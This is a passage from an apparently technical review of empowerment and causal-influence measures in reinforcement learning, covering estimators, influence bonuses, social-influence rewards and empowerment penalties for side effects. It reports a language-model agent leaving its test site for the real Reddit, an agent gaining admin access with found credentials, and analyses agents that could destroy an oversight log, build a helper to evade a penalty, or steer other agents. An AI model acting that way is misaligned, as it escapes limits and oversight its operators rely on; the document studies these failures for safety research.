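Seitzer and colleagues tested their estimator on a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and puts it somewhere else. To score the estimator, they needed to know in which states the arm could affect the object, which the simulator doesn't provide. They placed the gripper at 133,000 starting points, applied the largest possible movement in six directions from each, and recorded where it ended up. This gave them an ellipsoid of positions the gripper could reach in one step, which they enlarged to allow for the size of the gripper and the object. They counted the arm as having influence if the object was inside the ellipsoid or if the gripper touched the object during the next step. By this rule, the arm had influence in 45.3% of the test states.

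The main score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen state where the agent has influence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen state where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A second score, average precision, is the fraction of states flagged as having influence that really do, averaged over different thresholds. A simpler test used an agent that slides an object along a line by hitting it.

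| Method | Pick-and-place, area under curve | Pick-and-place, average precision | Sliding, area under curve | Sliding, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Contact sensing | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Transformer attention | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Contact sensing misses states in which the arm could have touched the object but moved elsewhere. The entropy score measures how unpredictable the object's next position is. In practice, Seitzer and colleagues calculated the entropy that remains once the action is known, which is the part the robot does not control. The entropy score probably did as well as it did because collisions are hard to predict. The attention score, from Pitis and colleagues, uses the internal weights of a transformer, a type of neural network, to estimate how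 much the prediction for the object depends on the action. Here it did no better than guessing.

Causal action influence performed gradually worse as Seitzer and colleagues added random noise to the observations. It also performed worse on a harder set of states, taken from an arm that moved at random and had influence in only 3.3% of them. In one episode, the arm briefly touched the object and then hovered nearby. The ellipsoid rule counted the hovering as influence, but the estimate stayed low. Seitzer and colleagues think a better model would fix such cases, though they acknowledge that the rule is sometimes wrong.

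The rule depends mostly on whether the object is close enough to reach, so the distance from gripper to object would probably have scored well too, but the comparison didn't include it. The results show that the estimator can learn to detect when an object is within reach without being given a definition. They don't show whether the number of bits is accurate, because the rule gives only a yes or no.

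### Predicting the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende avoid modelling the environment at all. They start from the fact that mutual information is symmetric, so we can write it as the uncertainty about the action before and after seeing the outcome:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

The first term is easy, because the agent knows how it chooses its actions. The second depends on $p(a \mid s', s)$, the true probability of each action given the outcome, which we don't know. Suppose we replace it with a network's prediction $q(a \mid s', s)$, called a decoder. Then

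$$H(A \mid S', s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid s', s) \,\big\|\, q(\cdot \mid s', s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over actions and outcomes. A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only make the right-hand side larger. Substituting this into the first equation gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \ge H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s', s)\big]$$

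The gap equals the divergence we dropped, so the bound is exact if the decoder is perfect. The formula no longer contains the transition probabilities, so we only need examples of actions and their outcomes.

For the two-button lamp that works 90% of the time, a perfect decoder gives the button that matches the lamp a probability of 0.9, and the bound equals the true value, 0.53 bits. An underconfident decoder that always gives it 0.6 yields only 0.20 bits. An overconfident one that gives it 0.9999 yields −0.33 bits, because the one case in ten when it is wrong lowers the bound sharply. A low value may therefore mean a bad decoder rather than little influence, which makes the bound risky to use as a penalty.

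To estimate empowerment, Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and changing the distribution over actions. The second step favors actions that the decoder can infer from their outcomes. With a perfect decoder and a temperature of 1, this step is the same as a round of Blahut-Arimoto. They also train another network to output the empowerment directly, so the final estimate is an approximation, not a strict bound. They compared their estimates with exact values in mazes with up to 400 states. Although the method took only images of the mazes as input, its estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, and in a two-room maze the two had a correlation of 1.00.

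We can also derive a bound by predicting the outcome from the action, as *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) explains. This requires the entropy of the outcomes, which is usually harder to find than the entropy of the agent's own choices.

An upper bound is easier to get. If we drop $H(A \mid S', s)$ from the first equation, we see that the information can't exceed $H(A \mid s)$. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this bound to people writing text, using a language model to estimate how unpredictable their next words are. The bound can be very loose. For example, a robot that waves at random is unpredictable but has no influence over a vase across the room.

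### Skills and recorded data

Methods that learn skills use the same lower bound, with a random label $z$ in place of the action. With $M$ equally likely labels, the bound is $\log_2 M$ plus the average of $\log_2 q(z \mid s_+, s)$, where $s_+$ is a later state. The estimate can't exceed $\log_2 M$, however much influence the agent has.

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem in deterministic worlds with continuous states. If the paths of the skills never cross after the start, the information is $\gamma \log_2 M$, where $M$ is the number of skills and $\gamma$ is the discount factor that determines how far ahead $s_+$ tends to be. With 16 skills and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 3.96 bits, whether the skills lead to opposite ends of a building or to points a millimetre apart. They therefore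 add a fixed amount of noise to the actions, which makes nearby paths overlap and lowers the information.

Their main aim was to estimate empowerment from existing recordings, without letting the agent try anything. The difficulty is that a recording shows what an agent did but not which skill it was following, so there is no label for a decoder to predict. Their solution uses the fact that the information depends only on where each skill would lead. Let $F_z(s_+ \mid s)$ be the distribution of later states if the agent starts in $s$ and follows skill $z$, and let $F_z(s_+ \mid s, a)$ be the same distribution when the first action is $a$. The two are linked by a recursion:

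$$F_z(s_+ \mid s, a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, F_z(s_+ \mid s') + (1-\gamma)\,[s_+ = s]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. With probability $1-\gamma$ the later state is the current one, and otherwise it is drawn from the same distribution starting at the next state $s'$. A network can learn this distribution from single recorded steps, even if no recording follows skill $z$ from start to finish. The method then adjusts the skills so that they lead to more distinct states, updates the distributions, and repeats.

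Garg and colleagues say that earlier methods for learning from existing data measured effective empowerment, and that theirs is the first to estimate the maximum from recordings alone. The method keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, because the network's predictions for other actions would be unreliable. So if nobody in the recordings opened the door, the estimate will probably leave out whatever is behind it.

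### Contrastive estimates

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate effective empowerment by training networks to match actions with their consequences. Their aim was to measure a person's influence over later states so that a robot could learn to increase it. Each training batch contains $N$ recorded examples, each with a state, an action and a later state. A network scores every pairing of a state and action with a later state, and training raises the scores of the true pairings relative to the false ones. This method is called contrastive learning, and its usual objective is InfoNCE.

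After ideal training, the score tells us how much more likely the later state is after this state and action than it is overall. A second score, which leaves out the action, does the same for the state alone:

$$f(s, a, s_+) = \log_2 \frac{p(s_+ \mid s, a)}{p(s_+)} - c_1, \qquad g(s, s_+) = \log_2 \frac{p(s_+ \mid s)}{p(s_+)} - c_2$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $p(s_+)$, which would be very hard to estimate for images or text:

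$$f(s, a, s_+) - g(s, s_+) = \log_2 \frac{p(s_+ \mid s, a)}{p(s_+ \mid s)} + c_2 - c_1$$

The average of the first term on the right is the conditional mutual information between the action and the later state. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unknown. Myers and colleagues note that the constants don't affect which behaviour gives the person the most influence, which is all the robot needs. But they do affect the estimate of influence in bits.

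Poole and colleagues prove that the InfoNCE objective is a lower bound on mutual information. It cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, because the true pairing is always one of the $N$ that it compares, so a batch of 256 examples can show at most 8 bits. Other bounds do not have this limit, but Poole and colleagues found that estimates from these bounds vary widely from one sample to the next when the mutual information is large. The difference between the two scores is not a bound, because subtracting one lower bound from another can give a result that is too high or too low. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a modified objective, InfoNCE-anchor, with an extra parameter that can fix the scale of the scores and thereby remove the unknown constant.

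### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the contrastive method to language models that browse websites, use software tools and play text games. The goal is to measure an agent's general ability without writing tasks and scoring the answers. Counting works badly on text because different words can describe the same state, as in "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". The paper's method, EELMA, first uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains the two contrastive scores on an observation, the agent's action and an observation a random number of steps later. The estimate is the average difference between the scores. It measures effective empowerment because it reflects what the agent actually did.

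They checked EELMA on two games small enough for counting: moving around a grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counts was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the same order. When they reworded the observations at random, the typical error of counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, which they calculated with Blahut-Arimoto, and the agents succeeded less often.

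A comparison on WebArena, a set of realistic browsing tasks, covered four models from 2024 and 2025. On three of the four kinds of website, models with higher effective empowerment tended to do better at the tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But four models is a small sample, and pooling all the models and websites gave a correlation of only 0.39. This was still higher than the 0.16 reached by the best of several simple measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was.

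The shopping site was an exception, with no clear relationship between effective empowerment and performance, perhaps because its tasks required reasoning about prices more than finding the right page. On the copy of Reddit, one model, Qwen2.5-32B, was an exception because it had fairly high effective empowerment but did badly. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the test site for outside pages, often the real Reddit, which gave it many different places to go but didn't help with the task.

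In a customer-service test with three sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models had more effective empowerment on airline tasks (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) and also performed better. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, smaller models had more effective empowerment. They made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. Their actions did affect what they saw next, so the estimate arguably measured their influence correctly, but this kind of influence doesn't help customers.

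Song and colleagues also looked for individual actions that give an agent much more control. They changed the shopping site's administration pages so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference suggests that the method could help flag moments when an agent gains new access, without a list of such moments in advance. But true mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid logins were at least 0.09 bits too low on average, a third of the score for valid ones.

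## Rewarding influence: exploration and coordination

An agent that can estimate its influence can use the estimate as a reward. This is meant to address a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The simplest reward to write is a sparse one, which the agent gets only for completing the task. An untrained agent almost never completes the task, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

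In one task that Seitzer and colleagues used, a simulated arm has 50 steps to move an object to a target position. It loses 1 point for each step that the object is not at the target. An arm that never reaches the object scores −50, and so does an arm that picks it up and drops it just short of the target. Random movement seldom brings the object even that close, since a randomly moving arm could influence the object in only 3.3% of states.

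A common remedy is hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the target had been wherever the object ended up. A bad throw then becomes a good example of throwing to a different place. But if the arm never touched the object, the new target is where the object already lay, and the program learns nothing about moving it. Seitzer and colleagues used this method as their baseline and added causal action influence to it in three ways.

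### A bonus for influence

The first way is to add the influence score for the object, $C^j(s)$, to the task reward:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) + \lambda\, C^j(s)$$

$\lambda$ sets how much the bonus counts. In the comparison with other exploration methods, Seitzer and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and capped the score at 2, so the bonus was at most 0.4 a step. Suppose the arm reaches the object after 10 steps and then has the maximum influence over it for the remaining 40. Its total reward is −34 instead of −50. If it also gets the object to the target by step 20 and keeps it there, the total is −16. The reward therefore improves when the arm finds the object, long before it first succeeds at the task.

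Seitzer and colleagues first tried the bonus without any task reward. After 2,000 episodes, the arm had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. This is probably because almost every movement of the gripper moves an object it is holding, whereas an object on the table moves only if the gripper bumps into it. In one training run, the scores were highest after the arm had learned to lift, which fits this explanation.

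When they added the bonus to the task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than the baseline. This worked only with a suitable $\lambda$, because a bonus that is too large outweighs the task. They also capped the total reward at 0 so that no state could be worth more than having the object at the target. Even with the cap, if $\lambda = 0.5$, an arm with the maximum score gets $-1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 0$ wherever the object is, so it has no reason to take the object to the target.

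They also tried a flat bonus for every state whose score exceeded a threshold, which worked less well. They describe the test as preliminary, but it is some evidence that the size of the score is useful, not only whether the score is above zero.

### Trying influential actions

A bonus tends to send the arm back to states it has already visited. The second method instead changes how the arm explores. In the baseline, 30% of the arm's actions are random. For each of these, Seitzer and colleagues drew a random sample of actions and chose the one that the model predicted would have the most unusual effect on the object. If none seemed to have an effect, the arm acted randomly as before.

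Replacing any fraction of the random actions helped, and the arm learned about twice as fast. Combining this method with the bonus worked better still. The combination also beat two kinds of curiosity reward: VIME, which rewards an agent for learning how its environment works, and ensemble disagreement, which rewards it for going where several models make different predictions. Ensemble disagreement came closer to matching the combination than VIME did.

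### Replaying influential episodes

The third method changes how often the arm learns from each past episode. The learning program stores episodes and trains on samples from them, but early in training most samples show the arm moving through empty air. Seitzer and colleagues ranked the episodes by total influence and sampled each in proportion to one divided by its rank. With 1,000 stored episodes, the top one supplies about 13% of the training samples and the hundredth about 0.13%.

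They ranked whole episodes because an arm trained only on moments of contact would not learn the value of the earlier states, in which it reaches towards the object. Prioritising particular states within an episode brought no improvement.

They tested this on pushing, pick-and-place, and the task with the turning table, where the object can travel far without the arm moving it. The arm reached 60% success 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with prioritized experience replay, an established method that favors samples where the program's prediction of future reward was most wrong. Ranking by influence also matched or beat ranking by the energy the arm had transferred to the object, which required knowledge of the simulator's physics.

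Of the three methods, replay helped most on its own. Combining two or all three cut the number of episodes needed by a factor of 4 to 10. With all three, the arm succeeded at picking and placing 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes. But influence-based replay took more computing time, with a training run lasting about 8 hours, compared with about 4 for the baseline. The extra computing is worthwhile for a physical robot, which is slow and wears out, but less obviously so in a fast simulator.

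### Varying what the robot can't influence

Knowing where influence is absent is useful too. Armengol Urpí and colleagues create new training examples by swapping objects between recordings when the robot can't influence them. In one experiment, a robot learned from recordings in which a cabinet was always open when somebody opened the microwave and always closed when somebody moved the kettle. It then had to open the microwave with the cabinet closed. A robot trained on the recordings alone failed, because it had learned to associate the open cabinet with the task. With the swapped examples, it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. When the swaps were instead based on a transformer's attention weights, as in the work of Pitis and colleagues, the robot succeeded about 20% of the time.

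In a larger test with six kitchen tasks, the researchers put the other objects into unfamiliar arrangements. The table gives the fraction of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Swaps based on influence | Swaps based on attention | Recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sliding cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stove burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
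| Light switch | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Armengol Urpí and colleagues think the scores are low because the recordings don't show how to do those tasks from the robot's starting position. Swapping can put a recorded movement into a new setting, but it can't supply one that nobody recorded. Its benefit was also limited in another experiment, in which an arm pushed two cubes. Swapping made little difference when the robot had all 20,000 recordings, but it helped when the robot had only a fifth of them.

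### A four-legged robot that pushes boxes

In *CAIMAN*, Yuan and colleagues applied the influence bonus to a walking robot. One neural network moves the legs, and another sends it speed and direction commands five times a second. The network that sends the commands gets a task reward when the box is close to the target, a bonus for influence over the box, and a small penalty for abrupt changes of command.

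To calculate the bonus, the robot needs a model of how boxes move so that it can tell where it has influence, but it has to push boxes to learn that model. Yuan and colleagues therefore start with a simple rule. If the robot is near the box and moving towards it, the box moves away at a matching speed. Otherwise, the box stays still. A neural network then learns to correct this rule for effects such as friction and collisions.

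They also make the weight of the bonus grow with the influence score. A score of 0.00012 earns a bonus of 0.0048, and a score twice as high earns 0.0288, six times as much. These scores are tiny, but only the size of the bonus relative to the other rewards matters. The task reward is 15 or 40 points, depending on the task, so the robot still has a strong reason to deliver the box.

The robot had to push a box to a target in an open space, then around one wall, then past several walls. Yuan and colleagues compared the influence bonus with a bonus for staying near the box and with two versions of random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One version counted any unfamiliar state, and the other counted only unfamiliar states of the box.

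In the open space, the influence bonus, the bonus for staying near the box and the box-only novelty bonus did best. With walls, only the influence bonus and the box-only novelty bonus had notable success, and the influence bonus ended with a higher success rate. The starting rule alone and a model learned from scratch both failed with walls. The general novelty bonus failed in every task because it led the robot to wander without doing anything useful.

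Much of the benefit came from specifying that the box mattered. Restricting the novelty bonus to the box turned a complete failure into the second-best method. Seitzer and colleagues similarly found that ensemble disagreement worked best when it covered only the object's position. The influence bonus is always tied to an entity that somebody chose, which gives it an advantage over any method that has to discover what is important.

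When Yuan and colleagues moved the target to random places in front of the wall, a robot that reused the model from the earlier wall task learned much faster than one that started from scratch. The finished policies also worked without further training on a real robot, a Unitree Go2, which pushed a 5.5-kilogram box around an obstacle. All position data came from a motion-capture system, so the test didn't show whether the robot could find the box with its own sensors.

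### Empowerment weighted by the task

In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) try to make empowerment favor relevant actions without naming an object. They start from soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that gives agents a bonus for unpredictable actions. They subtract from this bonus the unpredictability that remains once the next state is known, which leaves the mutual information between the action and the next state.

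They then weight each component of the action by how strongly it seems to affect the reward. Suppose a robot can turn a door handle with one hand and wave the other. A bonus for unpredictability encourages the robot to vary both movements. Rewarding mutual information does too, because waving changes where the free hand ends up. Only the weights discourage waving, because it doesn't help open the door.

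Cao and colleagues tested the method on 39 simulated tasks, including walking and using tools. In the hardest, a robotic hand with up to 28 controllable joints had to open a door. Their method succeeded nearly every time after 700,000 steps, while three other algorithms made no significant progress.

The method also swaps irrelevant parts of the state between recordings, so Cao and colleagues removed the empowerment term to measure its separate effect, which varied across eight movement tasks. Without the term, the average score fell from 12,594 to 10,986 for a simulated running animal and from 936 to 785 for a one-legged robot learning to stand. A four-legged walker's score fell only from 6,418 to 6,295, which is within the variation between training runs.

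A related method, *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), learns which variables affect which, uses empowerment to explore and improve that model, and then trains the policy with a curiosity reward. Cao and colleagues instead learn their weights from the task reward. This makes their empowerment term more relevant to the task, but less useful for a robot that has never received a reward and therefore cannot learn the weights.

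### Influence over other agents

The entity that an agent influences can also be another agent. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for changing what others do. For agent $k$, the reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D\Big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde{a}^k} p(\tilde{a}^k \mid s^j)\, p(a^j \mid \tilde{a}^k, s^j)\Big)$$

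where $s^j$ is what agent $j$ observes and $\tilde{a}^k$ is an action that agent $k$ could have taken. The calculation asks how $j$ would have acted if $k$ had done something else. Since the agents are neural networks, the researchers can answer this by running $j$'s network again with a different action from $k$, while keeping $j$'s observations and memory the same.

Averaging the reward over agent $k$'s actions gives the mutual information $I(A^k; A^j \mid s^j)$ between the two agents' actions. This is causal action influence with the other agent's action as the outcome, except that the influencer's actions are drawn from its own policy instead of uniformly at random. Jaques and colleagues reward the individual terms rather than the average so that agents can learn which of their actions have an effect.

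Suppose an agent moves a tenth of the time and otherwise stands still, in view of a neighbour. The neighbour heads for the apple trees with probability 0.9 when the agent moves and 0.1 when it doesn't. Moving then gives the agent a reward of 1.79 bits, while standing still gives it 0.04, for an average of 0.21 bits. The agent gets more reward for a rare signal that changes what the neighbour does than for its usual behaviour.

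The researchers tested the reward in two games for five agents, who get a point for each apple they pick. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, but an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. In both games, each agent has an incentive to pick apples at the others' expense.

Groups with the influence reward collected more apples than groups without it, which hardly learned at all in Harvest. In one Cleanup group, the agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Its neighbours couldn't see as far, so its movements in effect signalled to them that apples had appeared, although it had no built-in way to communicate.

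In a separate test, one agent was locked in a box and another was outside with plenty of apples. Opening the box would let the trapped agent pick apples too. An outside agent rewarded only for apples never opened the box, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps.

### Helpful and harmful influence

The box test ended well partly because the box started out locked. The formula rewards changes in another agent's behaviour whether or not they benefit that agent. If the box had started open and the influencer could lock it, locking it could also have earned a reward. In both apple games, agents can fire a beam, losing 1 point themselves and making anyone it hits lose 50. An agent that used the beam to chase others away would also have influence. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that the result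 may depend on the game and on the weight of the influence reward.

They argue that influence through messages is safer, because listeners act to get apples and can ignore what they hear, so a message should influence them only if it helps them. In a second experiment, the agents could send each other symbols, and the influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose the symbols. The groups again collected more apples, and in Cleanup the best results came from training the messages on influence alone. Listeners responded selectively, with influence above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

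Agents that were influenced more also tended to collect more apples. Across 100 training runs with different settings, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the idea that the messages were useful, but settings that helped agents learn in general could have increased both influence and apples. The argument also depends on the agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that lies loses its listeners over time but might gain from lying to a stranger.

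Both experiments used the other agents' actual networks to calculate influence. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions by watching them and used these predictions to calculate its influence reward. The method still worked, and the groups did better than those trained with an earlier method in which agents could see each other's rewards. To avoid relying on poor predictions, agents were rewarded only for influencing others they could see, which may also have encouraged them to stay close together.

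Jaques and colleagues describe another case in which an influence reward taught an agent only to stay close. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius designed a video-game opponent that tried to maximize the information between its actions and the player's next state, and it mostly just followed the player around.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by contrast, agents try to control their own future states, and other agents matter only as a source of interference. An agent can be selfish or altruistic depending on whose empowerment it maximizes. The influence reward doesn't allow for this choice, because it doesn't depend on whether the influence benefits either agent.

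### Rewards for being influenced

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, suggest that people want to be influenced as well as to influence others. They tested this idea with two simulated agents on a circular track. An agent feels the same buzz whether it crosses the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", which moves with it at a fixed distance. When the two agents cross each other, both feel the buzz, but when one crosses the other's shadow, the other feels nothing and so can't respond.

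The influence reward depends on the mutual information between the pattern of buzzes an agent causes by moving and the pattern it then feels while keeping still. The second reward, called impressionability, depends on the mutual information between the pattern an agent feels while keeping still and the pattern it then produces itself. Agents receive each reward for recent increases in the information, so they have to keep developing their interaction.

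With both rewards, the agents spent more time crossing each other than crossing the object or the shadow. A curiosity reward, which encouraged them to look for surprises where their predictions were confident, didn't produce this preference, because the agents could find surprises with the fixed object too. Removing the impressionability reward didn't change how often they crossed each other. The agents took turns influencing each other, and an agent close enough to influence its partner was also close enough to be influenced.

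The two social rewards made a difference in a task where only one agent could earn points. Only that agent saw a signal showing which half of the track its partner should be in, and it got a point for each step the partner spent there. Without the social rewards, the partner didn't cooperate. With both, the first agent learned to guide the partner to the correct half by interacting with it there. The agents did worse with only the influence reward, since neither had a reason to follow the other.

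Fernando and colleagues present this as a way for cooperation, such as that between a teacher and a learner, to begin without a shared payoff. But the experiment also shows that an agent rewarded for responding to others is easy to steer for someone else's benefit. The partner went where it served the first agent's goal, though it gained no points itself. Whether this is teaching or exploitation depends on that goal, which the rewards don't measure.

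### Do people explore this way?

The simulated track comes from an experiment with people, who controlled their positions with a mouse and felt the crossings as buzzes. Fernando and colleagues report that pairs spent most of their time interacting with each other rather than the objects or shadows. Since a shadow moves exactly like the person it belongs to, the difference must be that the person can respond. But the experimenters had asked participants to press a button when they thought they had found the other person, so the preference may reflect the instructions more than a natural drive.

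Fernando and colleagues cite research in which babies at first pay most attention to events that follow reliably from their own movements, and after about three months prefer events that follow less reliably, such as another person's reactions. Babies also become very distressed when a parent suddenly stops responding and keeps a still face. These findings suggest that babies care about having an effect on others, though the parent also withdraws warmth and attention, which babies may miss just as much.

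*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) studies this more directly by looking at which interventions children and adults choose when they are learning how something works. Both groups were sensitive to how controllable and how variable the outcomes were. Mutual information combines these two properties. It is zero for a lever that always has the same result, and also for one whose results vary regardless of how you move it. The paper argues that empowerment could help connect theories in which people learn the causes of what they see with theories in which they learn to get rewards. It describes its experiments as a first set. Sensitivity to both properties also doesn't show that people combine them the way mutual information does.

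### Influence without a goal

The arm that learned to lift an object with no task reward is the best evidence here that influence is useful without a goal. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that rewarding influence prepares a robot for later tasks. It probably does if those tasks involve moving that object, but the experiment measured only the lifting, not whether the arm then learned other tasks faster. The researchers also chose the object, and a bonus for influence over a light switch might have trained the robot to flick the switch instead.

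How a robot uses the measure affects what else it learns. For the robot with ten actions, one of which breaks the vase, the influence bonus adds $\lambda$ times 0.47 bits to its reward for each step it spends beside the standing vase, whichever action it takes. If the vase can't be repaired, breaking it ends the bonus, so a far-sighted robot would leave it intact. This protection disappears if the state also records where the pieces are, because the robot can then keep influencing them.

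Choosing the most influential action is more dangerous. Breaking the vase has the most unusual outcome, so the robot will do it whenever that action is among those sampled. With 32 samples, as in Seitzer and colleagues' experiments, the robot has a 97% chance of breaking the vase the first time it experiments beside it. This does no harm in a simulator and may teach the robot something, but in a house somebody would have to exclude the action in advance.

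Influence-based replay doesn't directly change the robot's goals. It makes the robot learn more from episodes with the vase, including any reward or penalty for breaking it. If the task reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will learn nothing about the vase's value, however often it replays episodes in which the vase breaks.

A bonus kept throughout training can also leave the robot with a lasting tendency to seek influence, even when the task doesn't require it. Seitzer and colleagues found that gradually reducing the bonus to zero didn't improve learning. But they were measuring success at the task, and a designer who wants influence to guide only early exploration would still have a reason to phase out the bonus.

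## Penalising influence: why fewer bits need not mean less impact

Turning the influence bonus into a penalty only takes a change of sign. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered doing this with empowerment. In their example, a robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in its reward concerns the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking it, but might not think of every socket the robot could short out or every wall it could damage. A penalty on influence needs no such list:

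$$r(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) - \lambda\, \mathfrak{E}_n(s)$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}_n(s)$ is the robot's $n$-step empowerment, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a bit.

### The argument for the penalty

A penalty on empowerment depends on what an agent is able to do, whereas most penalties depend on what it does. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot about to carry a bucket of water into a room of delicate electronics. They would rather it left the bucket outside, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there, because it might trip or its program might contain a mistake. Similarly, an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with the key has more, because it can soon get out and affect other things. Penalising empowerment gives the agent a reason not to pick up the key.

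Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, penalising even a rough measure of impact that ignores values might prevent a lot of damage.

Suppose the room contains 20 computers, and a robot with a bucket of water has time to soak any combination of them. That makes $2^{20}$ possible outcomes, or 20 bits of empowerment over the computers. Without water, the robot has 0 bits. The penalty therefore rises as soon as the robot arrives with the bucket, before it has done any harm.

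But the robot has 20 bits of influence because it can choose *which* computers to soak. If it could only soak all of them or none, it would have 1 bit, though the worst outcome would be the same.

### A switch, a notebook and a vase

Amodei and colleagues recognized this problem and gave three counterexamples to their own proposal. In one, an agent can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. It has two options, so its empowerment is at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, the same as if the button controlled a bedside lamp. If the agent had a separate switch for each home, its empowerment would be a million bits, though it could do no more damage. They concluded that empowerment measures "precision of control over the environment more than total impact".

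In another example, a bystander records every action the agent takes in a notebook. The notebook then contains the agent's whole sequence of actions, so empowerment is at its maximum, which for ten possible actions and 60 steps is $60 \times \log_2 10 = 199$ bits. An agent penalised for these bits has a reason to hide from the bystander or destroy the notebook. This is a serious drawback if the notebook is a log that engineers use to check on the agent.

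The last counterexample is the vase. A robot has 1 bit of empowerment over a standing vase beside it and none over a broken one, assuming that the pieces don't count. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the robot has to work beside the vase for 100 steps. Its penalty totals 10 points if it leaves the vase alone, but only 0.1 if it breaks the vase in the first step. It will therefore break the vase unless it would lose more than 9.9 points in some other way by doing so.

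| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Worst the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| One switch for a million homes | 1 | Black out a million homes |
| A switch for a bedside lamp | 1 | Leave a bedroom dark |
| A cup that fits in eight places | 3 | Put the cup in the wrong place |
| A bystander recording 60 actions | 199 | Fill a notebook |
| A standing vase within reach | 1 | Break the vase |
| A broken vase within reach | 0 | Nothing more |

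If we measure empowerment at the agent's own sensors, as Klyubin and colleagues do, an agent could also reduce the penalty by covering its camera. Amodei and colleagues avoid this by defining empowerment over the future state of the environment, but then somebody has to decide what that state includes.

An agent can also get around the penalty by building a helper. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews earlier work on measures of what an agent itself is able to do. If such a measure discourages an agent from gaining abilities, the agent can create a second agent that gains them instead. This works if the first agent doesn't control the second and the measure doesn't penalise creating it. A robot could then have very low empowerment while its helper does whatever the robot's task requires.

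### Rewarding empowerment, or penalising its loss

The penalty can encourage a robot to break things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that rewarding empowerment instead would discourage irreversible damage, but would also encourage interference. In their example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A robot can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the robot is rewarded for empowerment, it has a reason to take the dish, because it can no longer move the sushi once the customer has eaten it.

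They consider penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline state. If the baseline is the state that results when the robot does nothing, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the robot doesn't have to prevent this to avoid a penalty. Breaking the vase now carries a penalty of 1 bit, as it should.

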